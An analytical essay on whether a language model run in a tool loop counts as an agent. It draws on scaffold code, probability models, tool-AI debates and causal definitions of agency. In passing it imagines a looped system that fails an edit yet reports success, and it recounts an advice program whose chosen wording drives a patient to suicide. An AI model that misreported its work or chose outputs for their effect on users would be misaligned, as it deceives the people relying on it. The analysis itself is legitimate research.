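# Does running a language model in a loop make it an agent?

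## What it means to run a model in a loop

A language model is a program that takes text (the prompt) and produces a continuation. It generates the continuation one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word, and draws each token from a probability distribution computed from all the text before it. One run on one prompt is a model call. A call does not change the model's parameters, and the next call starts from whatever text the caller supplies.

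Since about 2023, developers have written software that calls a model repeatedly, carries out the actions named in its output, and puts the results into the next prompt. They call the combined system an agent. Such systems now repair bugs in large code bases. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) describes one that builds a simulation of an electrical converter, runs it, reads the measurements and revises the design, a cycle that engineers until recently carried out by hand. A single model call only produces text, and the software that does the rest can be very short. It is therefore fair to ask whether the looped system has any of the properties that matter for agency (pursuing a goal, persisting, adapting to consequences) or is just a model that runs more than once.

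### The loop and its parts

Without error handling, the code comes to six lines:

```
history = instructions + list of tools + task
for turn in 1 to limit:
    action = model(history)
    if action is a final message: stop
    result = carry_out(action)
    history = history + action + result
```

The loop is everything from the second line down. The scaffold is all the software around the model, including the loop, the prompts, the tools, any long-term memory and the stopping rule. Some developers call it a "harness". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole system as the sum of a language model and a harness.

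*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's coding agent for use on a programmer's own machine. The user asks for an architecture diagram in the project's README file. On the first turn, the model receives its instructions, descriptions of the tools, a note on file permissions, the working directory and the request. It outputs a shell command, `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The scaffold runs the command and appends the command and the printed text to the history. On the second turn, the model receives all of that again, plus the README, and outputs a command that writes a diagram into the file. Bolin's account skips this step, and a real run might take a dozen calls to complete it. The scaffold runs the edit and appends the confirmation. On the third turn, the model outputs only a message that the diagram is in place, with no command, so the loop stops and control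 returns to the user.

Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the scaffold sends the entire history each time. On the third turn, the model has access to the fact that it edited the file only because its input records the edit. Li and colleagues point out that the model has no access to the elapsed time, or even the number of tokens it has generated so far, unless the loop writes them into that input. Codex also condenses the history once it passes a set length, and from then on the model works from the shorter version.

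The six lines add repetition to a bare model. They also add feedback, since `carry_out` returns something the model did not write, and a history, which is the only memory this simple system has. They add affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. Codex offers the model a shell, a tool for updating a plan, web search, and whatever else the user plugs in. The loop also comes with a stated goal and a stopping rule, but both are minimal. The goal is a sentence in the prompt, stored in the same history as the file listings. Codex stops when the model's output contains no tool call. No line of the loop checks whether the README contains a diagram, so if the model's first output had been a message claiming that the job was finished, the loop would have stopped there.

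In other scaffolds, ordinary code controls more of the process. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Seven use a plain sequential loop like the one above as their main structure, and in nine the model's output selects the tools and steers the exploration. One, Aider, gives the model no tools. The user picks the files, the model writes an edit, and the scaffold runs the tests. If they fail, the scaffold calls the model again with the error message, up to a fixed number of times. Aider's persistence after a failing test therefore comes from a few lines of Python. Another, Agentless, is a pipeline of ten stages with no feedback between them, so it hardly counts as a loop. Eleven of the 13 combine several control structures. Anyone who credits "the agent" with persistence or planning therefore has to check which part of the system supplies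 it.

### What people mean by "agent"

The word "agent" has long caused confusion. In a blog post, *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) recalls asking for definitions on Twitter and getting 211. He settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal," where "to achieve a goal" means that the loop has a stopping condition. By that definition, everything built like the pseudocode is an agent. But Willison also writes that humans have agency, because they form their own goals and act on them, and that AI agents do not. He is using "agent" in a weaker sense that doesn't require agency, and much of the dispute over looped models comes from people switching between that sense and the stronger one.

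Van Duijn and colleagues ask for slightly more. Their agents act, observe the effect, and use the feedback to adapt their action policy. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action for each possible history. The README run meets this requirement only on a loose reading. Its behaviour adapted, because the second command depended on what the first one returned, but the policy that produced both commands did not change.

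*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful definition for the thick sense. It defines agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals, and it treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. In the README run, the scaffold supplies the affordances, and the intelligence comes almost entirely from the model, although feedback gives it facts to work with. That leaves goal-directedness, which is the tendency to choose actions for the outcome they bring about and to change them when they would no longer bring it about. The second half of that definition matters most. A system that issues the same edit whether or not the file is writable is not directed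 at getting a diagram into the file, however its prompt is worded.

"Looped model" is a neutral name for a language model run in a loop. An agent in the fuller sense is a system that shows substantial goal-directedness, and whether looped models do is an open question.

### The probability of a run

The construction has a simple mathematical form. Write $h_t$ for the history at the start of turn $t$, $a_t$ for the action on that turn and $r_t$ for the result. Let $M(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the model outputs action $a$ after reading history $h$, and $E(r \mid h, a)$ the probability that the environment then returns result $r$. Starting from $h_1$ (instructions, tools and task), a run of $T$ turns has probability

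$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} M(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(r_t \mid h_t, a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, r_t).$$

*BACAM* (2026), a paper on merging models for multi-turn tasks, gives nearly the same expression but splits the model's factor into a reasoning step and an action.

Suppose, using invented numbers for the README task and treating all wordings of the same command as one action, that the model reads the file first with probability 0.9, then makes a particular edit with probability 0.5, then reports success with probability 0.8. If both commands always work, each $E$ is 1 and the run has probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. If the edit fails one time in ten because the file is locked, the second $E$ falls to 0.9 and the probability of this run falls to about 0.32. The difference of about 0.04 shifts to runs with an error message in the history, where the model's next output depends on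 how it responds to error messages.

The environment includes more than the outside world. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report on a family of models that MiniMax trained for agent work, draws the boundary at the model's output, so tools, memory and the scaffold's management of the history all belong to $E$. When a scaffold condenses the history, the update rule on the right of the formula also changes, and the model may be unable to tell a full record from a rewritten one. The environment also has states that never reach the history, such as the contents of a file that no command has opened, and $E$ averages over them.

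The goal has no factor of its own in the formula. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026), which uses the same set-up for partially observed environments, includes the instruction or goal as one more item in the history. By contrast, the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) follows the theory of reinforcement learning, a way of training systems with rewards, and defines an agent's objective as finding the policy with the highest expected return, where return is the discounted sum of rewards. This objective describes what the designer wants from training. The model receives no reward while it works on the README, and we can't infer a goal from the formula just because the textbook definition of an agent includes one.

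The model already runs in a loop when it produces a single output. It generates one token at a time, each conditioned on the earlier ones, so $M(a \mid h)$ is a product over tokens. Nothing enters from outside between tokens. The scaffold adds outside input through $E$, so saying "it only adds repetition" slightly understates what it does, whether or not the result is an agent.

### Three readings of "beyond the loop"

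The question whether there is anything beyond the loop can mean three things:

1. Do the parts fix the run?
2. Can tests of the model on isolated prompts predict the run?
3. Does a goal of the whole system explain the run better than the single choices do?

The answer to the first question is trivially yes. Once someone specifies $M$, $E$, the starting history and the stopping rule, they can calculate the probability of every possible run by multiplication. This is not evidence for or against agency, because any two things that take turns have a formula like this. The product would still hold if a human programmer's dispositions replaced $M$, and nobody would conclude from this that the programmer has no goals.

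Predicting a run is harder because the formula applies $M$ to histories that the model and the environment produce together, while a tester who gives the model isolated prompts sees $M$ only on histories the tester wrote. Testing every possible history would solve this, but there are too many. With 20 plausible actions per turn and one possible result for each, ten turns already give about $10^{13}$ histories. Prediction therefore depends on whether the model's behaviour on the histories it reaches resembles its behaviour on the tested prompts. This is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between models and tasks.

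A result in the MiniMax report suggests that small differences in the history can matter a lot. When the developers removed the model's earlier reasoning from the history before each call but kept its actions and their results, the model did worse on agent benchmarks, especially on long tasks such as extended web research. They had trained the model with its reasoning kept in, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. Whatever the cause, a test that ignores what the scaffold keeps and discards would miss this effect.

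To explain a run by a goal is to claim that one fact about the system (it is working towards a diagram in the README) accounts for its actions across many circumstances, including ones nobody has tried. We can test this claim by locking the file. If the system unlocks it where it has permission, or puts the diagram in a neighbouring document and tells the user why, then the goal correctly predicts the outcome even though the route has changed, whereas a list of individual choices would need a new entry for every obstacle. If the system instead attempts the edit, gets an error, and reports that it has added the diagram, then the goal is a poor predictor, and the run is better explained locally, by the fact that a report of success is likely at that point in a transcript. In both cases, the explanation by a goal is an alternative to other short descriptions of the same $M$ and $E$, not to the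 formula.

"More than the loop" can be a claim about prediction or about explanation, and either can be true without the other. Bengio and colleagues mention chess networks that propose a move at once, without searching ahead. In principle, tests on isolated positions could completely predict such a network's games, yet "it plays to win" is an excellent explanation of its moves. Conversely, isolated tests may fail to predict that a model will wander off task after fifty turns, and no goal explains the wandering. The serious disagreements about looped models concern these two readings, and an argument that settles one may not settle the other.

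### Two ways to loop a model

In the pseudocode the model's output *is* the action. The scaffold in effect asks what an agent would do next in this transcript and does that. But there is another way to build a working system out of a model, which is to ask it what would happen next if somebody took a given action, and to let ordinary code do the choosing. If $Q(r \mid h, a)$ is the model's probability for result $r$ and $U(r)$ is a score that the programmer assigns to results, the code picks

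$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_r Q(r \mid h_t, a)\, U(r),$$

and this rule takes the place of $M$ in the probability of a run. For the README, the code would list several candidate diagrams, obtain for each the probability that the user will accept it, and write the one with the highest.

Sampling actions requires a model that imitates competent people well, whereas choosing them by outcome requires predictions that stay correct when somebody intervenes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the second requirement the test of a useful world model, which has to predict how an action changes the environment and not only which observations tend to occur together. For example, projects with diagrams in their documentation may well have fewer bugs, but this does not mean adding a diagram removes any.

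In a system that samples, any goal must come from the prompt and what the model learned in training. In a system that chooses by outcome, the goal is $U$, which a programmer can read in the code. If $U$ is replaced, the same predictions serve another purpose. This separation appeals to Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026). In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose a model trained only to predict what is likely and never rewarded for what its outputs cause. Any agency a task requires then goes into explicit scaffold code that people can audit. Their own scaffold is mainly a filter rather than a maximiser like the rule above. It withholds an output when the predicted odds of harm, compared with staying silent, exceed a threshold. The proposal is still theoretical. It states requirements for preparing the training data but gives no finished algorithm, and its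 safety bound covers only the predictor, not an agent built around it.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described how easily someone could run a predictor in a loop. The user asks the predictor how to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, feeds back the resulting observations, and asks again. If this system pursues a goal, it does so even though the predictor is designed to have none. Anyone who thinks agency must be in the model has to account for this case.

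Working systems often mix the designs. Two agents in Rombaut's sample search a tree of possible actions. Moatless Tools attaches a reward between −100 and +100 to each step and passes it back up the tree, so later outcomes redirect the search. DARS-Agent samples several alternatives and has a language model pick one, without a numerical reward. Both agents sample candidates and then select among them in a separate step.

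### The model inside the loop

The type of model in the loop also matters. A base model comes from the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human-written text. In a loop, it continues the transcript as such text tends to continue. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on example answers and human ratings so that it replies as a helpful assistant, but a chat model's training may not have included any tool calls.

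Models trained on agent tasks are trained on runs of the loop itself. MiniMax's developers first trained their model on recorded runs in which reasoning alternates with actions and results. They then applied reinforcement learning to runs of up to 192,000 tokens, some with thousands of actions, and rewarded task performance, speed and well-formed intermediate steps. The update treats each output, paired with the history before it, as a separate training sample, but the credit for that output depends on how the rest of the run turned out. The set-up worked with hundreds of different scaffolds.

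Most agents in use today probably run on models of this last kind. The MiniMax report documents only one case, but Codex also ships with instructions written for a model variant that carries its name. If most agents do run on such models, few real products fit the popular picture of a passive text predictor that becomes an agent when somebody wraps a loop around it. Their models would already be trained to work in a loop, so an experiment on a deployed agent could not by itself separate what the scaffold contributes from what that training (on one view the true source of agency) has added to $M$.

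A cleaner experiment would put a base model in the loop, though even a base model isn't a perfect goal-free baseline. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a base model learns from text written by people, who have goals, so in imitating them it may infer the goal a certain kind of writer would have and produce the words that carry it out.

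## The view that the loop only repeats the model's choices

The most deflationary view is that running a model in a loop adds no property relevant to agency. If a run looks purposeful, either the individual outputs already had that purpose, or there was none and the run only looks purposeful because we see many outputs in a row.

### The same few lines for every agent

The argument starts from how little the loop does. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a small working coding agent called Ark and printed its full loop, which is 18 lines of Python. Ark's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every task, is 33 lines long. With OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini as its model, Ark solved eight of the ten tasks in Valente's own benchmark.

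Nothing in those 18 lines concerns bugs or programming languages. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the same basic cycle in Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenClaw. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses it to control a robot, with navigation and manipulation as the tools. The same loop works for editing software and for moving a robot, so it contains no knowledge of how to do either.

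*Agents* (2026), a blog post, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to a failing test. A weak agent edits the file and reports that it is done, while a strong agent also runs the tests, sees a failure, handles the case it missed and reruns the tests before reporting. Both use the same loop, and nothing in the loop makes the strong agent check its work. The post attributes the difference to the system prompt and, increasingly, to training that rewards passing tests. Both the prompt and the training affect the run through the model's outputs.

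If this view is right, changing the model should change the behaviour, and swapping one plain loop for another should not change it much. There is some support for both. Valente first ran Ark on two open-weight Qwen models, which had trouble keeping to the output format and writing usable patches. Ark did better after he switched to gpt-5.4-mini, but it was still under development, so this was not a clean comparison. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines and a shell as its only tool. Its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. Each system's developers reported their own scores, using different models at different dates, so the comparison shows only that a plain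 loop can be enough. SWE-bench also compares models by running them all in mini-SWE-agent, which makes sense only if the loop favours none of them.

This argument is only about the loop, and a scaffold can contain much more. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites an analysis of Claude Code that classed about 1.6% of the code as decision logic and the rest as safety controls, tool handling, history management and similar functions. Barbaste and colleagues also cite an experiment in which automatic changes to a scaffold's tools, middleware and long-term memory improved its results, so some things outside the model do matter. One can still defend the narrower claim that plain loops are much alike.

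### No agency, or agency already in the model

People who accept the fixed-loop argument can still disagree about whether there is any agency in the system at all.

On the text-only version of this view, a model call involves no agency. The call produces a likely continuation of the text, the scaffold matches part of it to a command, and repeating this a thousand times doesn't create an agent. *You've never talked to a language model* (2023), a blog post from the time of the uproar over Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calls it a category error to think you are talking to an entity inside a chatbot. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) extends the point to systems with tools, describing them as an "agentic facade" over statistical pattern mapping. It also reports the criticism that these systems have no goals apart from their prompts.

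That charge seems to me a weak argument against agency, because where a goal comes from doesn't determine whether behaviour is directed at it. An employee can pursue a goal set by a manager. The text-only version also explains very little. "Pattern mapping" describes both the agent that runs the tests and the one that doesn't, so it doesn't account for the difference between them.

On the role-play version, the agency was in the model before anyone wrote a loop, and the loop merely lets it act. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued early on that to predict text well, a model has to infer something about what the writer believes and wants. He illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions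 its author believes, without naming the author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, it wrote as that type 89% of the time.

The network as a whole had no consistent beliefs, since one article could contradict the next, and Andreas says it is clearly not an agent with intentions of its own. But it could act like a particular author on demand. He found a rougher version of this in a study of large models by Lin and colleagues, which used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%, and one full of conspiracy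 theories lowered it to under 20%, though neither prompt contained any facts about the questions.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes the simulator, which is the model plus the procedure for sampling from it, from the characters it produces. They argue that the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency, but that a character can appear to have them because the model learned from text full of characters who do. They write that a chatbot "acts, but it doesn't act *for itself*". They add that this distinction starts to seem moot once the chatbot can send email, because an email sent in character is still delivered. Their account of the simulator therefore supports the text-only version of the view, and their account of the characters supports the role-play version.

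The paper covers base models and leaves open whether the account survives further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that it largely does, because the training that turns a base model into an assistant selects and refines one character, which the paper calls the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of the system's agency belongs to that character, and one of their results gives a reason for doubt. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that offered it one of two tasks on a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was writing the user's words and not the Assistant's. A preference for the more agreeable task appeared across 50 variants, while the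 base model gave both outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues don't think the result settles where the agency is. But whatever produced the preference did so in a single call, without a loop, as one would expect on the role-play version.

This view accounts less well for commitment over time. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object. The chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without picking an object, so if the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different one. They note that the problem goes away if the chatbot writes its choice in hidden notes. A looped model's history can also record the choice, but the commitment then depends on that record as well as the model. In the abstract for Lehigh University's *Selfridge Lecture*, the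 philosopher David Chalmers goes further and identifies the "quasi-agents" we talk to with virtual entities tied to threads of conversational memory, rather than with models. If he is right, the code that creates and extends the thread does more than give tools to an agent that already exists.

### The thermostat objection

Suppose that every action in a run does come from a model call. It does not follow that every property of the run is a property of the model. A thermostat's switch closes when the air is colder than the set temperature and opens when it is warmer. The heater gives out heat when current flows. Neither of them, taken alone, keeps a room at 20 °C. Write $T$ for the room's temperature, $T_o$ for the temperature outside, $k$ for the rate at which the room loses heat, $p$ for the warming effect of the heater, and $s(T)$ for the switch, which is 1 below 20 °C and 0 otherwise.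 Then

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - T_o) + p\,s(T).$$

Let $p/k$ be 30 degrees (an invented figure). When it is 5 °C outside, a room with its switch jammed on settles at 35 °C, and one with its switch jammed off settles at 5 °C. A room with a working switch stays near 20 °C. If the weather turns to −5 °C, the room with the switch jammed on drops to 25 °C, but the room with the working switch still stays near 20 °C. This steadiness is a property of the whole circuit, since it disappears if we seal the switch in a box where the room's air can't reach it, even though the switch and the heater are unchanged. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) includes this point in its definition of regulation, where the states to be maintained are joint states of the agent and its environment.

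A looped model can have properties of this kind. Suppose that a model repairs a certain bug on 40% of attempts, and that a scaffold with a retry rule like Aider's allows five attempts in all. If the attempts are independent, $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%, of runs end with working code. The tests and the retry rule account for the difference between 40% and 92%. (Real attempts are not independent, since the model reads its earlier failures, and these may help it or lead it into further errors.)

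SWE-bench (2025) reports that mini-SWE-agent scored higher when it switched at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 than when it used either model alone. If the switch is a fair coin toss on each turn, the probability of any action, given the same history, is the average of the two models' probabilities, but the combined score is evidently not the average of their scores. The mixture could perhaps count as another model whose choices the loop repeats, but the advantage would then belong to a model that exists only because the scaffold combined two others.

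The premise that the model makes every choice is also false for many scaffolds. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) attributes runs that never end to loops without an effective limit on the feedback path, and that limit is in the surrounding code. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, the robot evaluates its results even when the model doesn't request it. Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, describes a growing practice of putting a second loop around the first. When the coding agent reports that it has finished, an outer program decides whether it has, and if not, sends it back to work or starts a fresh session. The task can therefore continue after the model's output would have ended it. Ronacher notes that the outer program often uses another model to judge. The judgement then still happens inside a model call, but the whole run can no longer be attributed to the dispositions of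 one model.

### Is feedback too common to matter?

The best reply to the thermostat objection is to accept that the loop provides feedback but deny that feedback has anything to do with agency. Central heating uses feedback too, and it is not an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a prompt by its loop, but notes that chess engines and rule-based automation also have such loops. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) traces the same loop back to self-managing computer systems that monitored, analysed, planned and executed long before anyone added a language model.

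Some definitions exclude the thermostat for this reason. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives it partial credit for feedback but classes it as a "delegated system", because it only compares the temperature with a setting and never judges whether anything about the situation matters. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves genuine agency for systems that deliberate using a model of the world. *Agents and Devices* (2018) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case. The rule "start heating when it is too cold" describes it about as simply as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting", so we gain little by crediting it with a goal.

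I think the reply succeeds against anyone who holds that feedback is sufficient for agency. It does not show that a looped model's feedback is like a thermostat's. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if it learned that its actions had different consequences. An ordinary thermostat does not meet this definition, because if its heater were rewired to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on as the room got colder. Locking the README file tests a looped model in a similar way, and a system that finds another way to deliver the diagram has adapted where the thermostat could not. The adjustment would happen inside a model call, which is consistent with the deflationary view, but the call could not have made it without the result that the loop fed back.

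*Discovering Agents* does not generally count a trained policy as an agent once its parameters are frozen, because it will no longer adapt. A looped model's parameters are also frozen, but its history keeps changing, so we have to test whether it adapts to the locked file. The answer may also depend on where we draw the system's boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that even a thermostat's boundary and goal can be specified in several ways, and that whether it counts as an agent depends on the choice.

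### What would count against the view

If the loop only repeats the model's choices, then tests on isolated prompts should predict how the model behaves in the loop. A tester could give the model hand-written histories and record how often it checks its work, gives up or breaks a rule. The tester could then use those frequencies to calculate how often whole runs should succeed or go wrong, and run the loop to compare. Large and systematic errors would count against the view. Feeding the model histories from real runs, one at a time, would reproduce the behaviour, but it would not be a fair test because the tester would have needed the loop to get the histories.

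Ronacher's complaint about code from long unsupervised runs suggests where such errors might appear. Models tend to respond to a local failure by adding a local defence, such as a fallback. A single edit of this kind can look like caution, but when every iteration adds another, the program becomes harder to understand while appearing more robust. This is one programmer's impression, and someone who thinks the loop only repeats the model's choices can fairly reply that the habit was already visible in single calls. That reply is harder to make about a model that errs more because its history contains its own errors, or about one that refuses a request in a chat and carries it out inside a scaffold.

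Such evidence would count most against the role-play version, since a character already in the model should behave recognisably with or without a loop. A defender could answer that different histories bring out different characters, but would then have to predict which history brings out which character. Almost no result would count against the text-only version, because it makes hardly any predictions about how a model's outputs fit together.

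## The view that the whole system is the agent

A system that runs a language model in a loop might be an agent even if the model itself is not. On this view, the model, selecting code, tools and history can together pursue a goal, even if the model has no goal of its own and every action comes from a model call. Similarly, the heating circuit holds a temperature that no part of it holds alone. People were arguing about this before anyone put a language model in a loop, when they asked whether developers could make a very capable AI safe by letting it only give advice.

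### Giving advice and carrying it out

Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea of a "tool AI" in 2011. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the user to decide whether to take it. In a passage quoted in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky compares two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from what follows it in nearly all modern software, and could then choose to build the tool version. He called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something.

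In the six-line loop, his proposal would replace `carry_out(action)` with `report(action)`. The model stays the same, and whether the result is an agent depends on one line of the surrounding code.

Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised for neglecting tool AI. He replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that the hard parts are inside the calculation. Karnofsky had sketched the calculation as a program that goes through every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the best action. No real program can do this for open-ended problems. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can check a solution exactly, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A general planner has to search selectively, so its plan depends both on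 how it searches and on what it searches for. It also has to model the world and work out what the user wants. A planner that only gives advice has to do all of this too.

Displaying the result also requires choices, because the full reason for a chess program's move is a tree of billions of move sequences, and something has to select what the user sees. If the program selects its reports by their predicted consequences, displaying a report becomes a way of acting. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, someone asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program only displays text saying that death is unavoidable and close, but the patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

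The example depends on the program scoring its reports by what happens after the user reads them. A program that ranks the treatments and then describes the top one, without scoring the description by its effects, would not favour that reply. So Yudkowsky's argument shows that removing the execute step doesn't guarantee a tool, though it doesn't show that every planner is an agent.

Gwern argues that people will put the execute step back anyway. If a human reviewer takes up half the time of every trade, even infinitely fast software can at most double the speed of trading. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mostly picked from its suggestions, and from about 2007 the humans' mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Gwern also argues that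 the ability to act makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to collect and how long to compute. An agent can imitate a tool by only communicating, so an agent with enough data to learn when actions help should do at least as well as a tool.

The economic argument has held up well. Codex, for example, runs shell commands that an advisory program would only list. The argument about intelligence is weaker because it ignores what the system breaks while learning when to act. Neither argument explains what makes a system an agent, but Gwern's passing remark about Google Maps is relevant. Google Maps is meant to get drivers to follow its routes, and when enough of them do, the traffic changes. Gwern calls these drivers "appendages" of the tool. If an obedient person can do the job of `carry_out`, we can't tell whether a system is a tool by reading its code.

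### A loop that gets a message answered

Suppose someone has sent a message and needs an answer by this evening. A predictor, which could be a language model, estimates the probability of getting one as 0.2 if the sender waits, 0.5 after a reminder and 0.7 after a phone call (all figures invented). A few lines of code then apply the $\arg\max$ rule given earlier, with a score of 1 for an answer and 0 for none. The expected score of each action is therefore its probability, so the code picks the phone call.

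The scaffold tries to place the call, and the phone company reports that the line is dead. The scaffold adds this to the history and queries the predictor again. The figure for a phone call drops to 0.05 rather than zero, because somebody may repair the line before evening. The other two figures stay the same. The code now picks the reminder.

Changing one word in the code would make it pick the lowest figure. The same predictor would then be useful to someone who wants the message to go unanswered, perhaps because a deadline will pass.

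| | Wait | Reminder | Phone call | Code picks highest | Code picks lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | phone call | wait |
| After news of the dead line | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | reminder | phone call |

The reversed system starts by waiting. When it is told that the line is dead, it places a call, because calling is now the action least likely to get an answer. This behaviour fits its goal, though somebody watching it ring a dead number would probably think it had broken down.

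The goal is in the selecting code, but the adaptation, switching to the reminder, takes the predictor, the code and the loop together. The system would keep choosing the call if the news didn't change the predictor's estimates, if the code always chose the call whatever the figures, or if the scaffold never added the news to the history. In each case, the chance of an answer would be 0.05 when it could have been 0.5.

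Someone who thinks that the loop only repeats the model's choices could correctly point out that the only step requiring intelligence was lowering 0.7 to 0.05, which the predictor did. But the predictor makes exactly the same revision in both systems, so nothing about it explains why one stops phoning and the other starts.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses the term "functional agency" for autonomy in choosing the means to a given goal, which the message system has, and distinguishes it from the stronger condition of generating one's own goals. One of its examples is a robotic hand that changes its policy when one of its grippers becomes less responsive, much as the message system does when the phone stops working. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) says that what agents can do depends on their "accessible history", meaning what they have learned and achieved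 as individual systems. Two copies of the same predictor will support different choices if only one has the news about the line in its history. That history is in the scaffold's files, so the individual system that has it is the scaffold and the model together.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* gives an experimental procedure for applying its criterion that an agent would act differently if its actions had different consequences. The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes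 the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse knows this, the mouse's chances of success swap and it goes left. A rock blocking a pipe also has a definite effect, but the rock would not behave differently if the pipe were wider.

The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

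The message system behaves in the same way, using the phone as a means of getting an answer. It changes its action when phone calls stop working. If the recipient is going to answer at noon whatever anybody does, all three probabilities are equal, the code takes the first action on its list, and the state of the phone line no longer affects its choice.

*Discovering Agents* also analyses a design similar to the message system. In an actor-critic system, which is common in reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic's objective is to estimate accurately, while the actor's is to get a high estimate from the critic. So if the critic's estimates stay fixed, a change in how actions affect the world doesn't change what the actor does. According to the paper, an analyst who modelled only the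 critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Modelling the two as a single agent avoids this mistake. The paper also accepts a description with two agents, so treating the whole system as the agent is legitimate here but isn't the only correct description.

A looped model, though, has frozen weights, unlike an actor and a critic in training. Taken literally, the criterion seems to exclude it, because its policy is the function $M$, which was fixed before the phone line failed. The failure changed the function's input, so the system only followed a branch that its policy already contained.

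The literal reading rules out too much. We could write a person's dispositions at breakfast as one function from everything that might happen that day to everything the person would do in response. By that standard, the person's policy doesn't change all day, even if they deal sensibly with a cancelled train. A more useful reading takes the policy to be what the system would do next in a given situation and treats the history as something that can change it, so news of the cancelled train changes the person's policy.

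Later work by some of the same researchers supports this reading. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) is explicitly about agents that can adapt without retraining. It measures them by regret, the shortfall from the best result available. If the predictions are right, a message system that kept phoning the dead line would have a regret of 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, and one that switched to the reminder would have none. The paper proves that when a policy's regret stays very small across all local changes to the environment, we can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from the policy alone. The dead phone line is only one such change, so a single successful switch is little evidence of what the model has learned.

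In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree that depends partly on speed. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. They suggest that language models belong on the highest of Dennett's levels, for agents that learn from others, because models learn much from human text and can learn some things from a prompt. On this account, a model with frozen weights can adapt quickly within a run but not adapt at all over a month.

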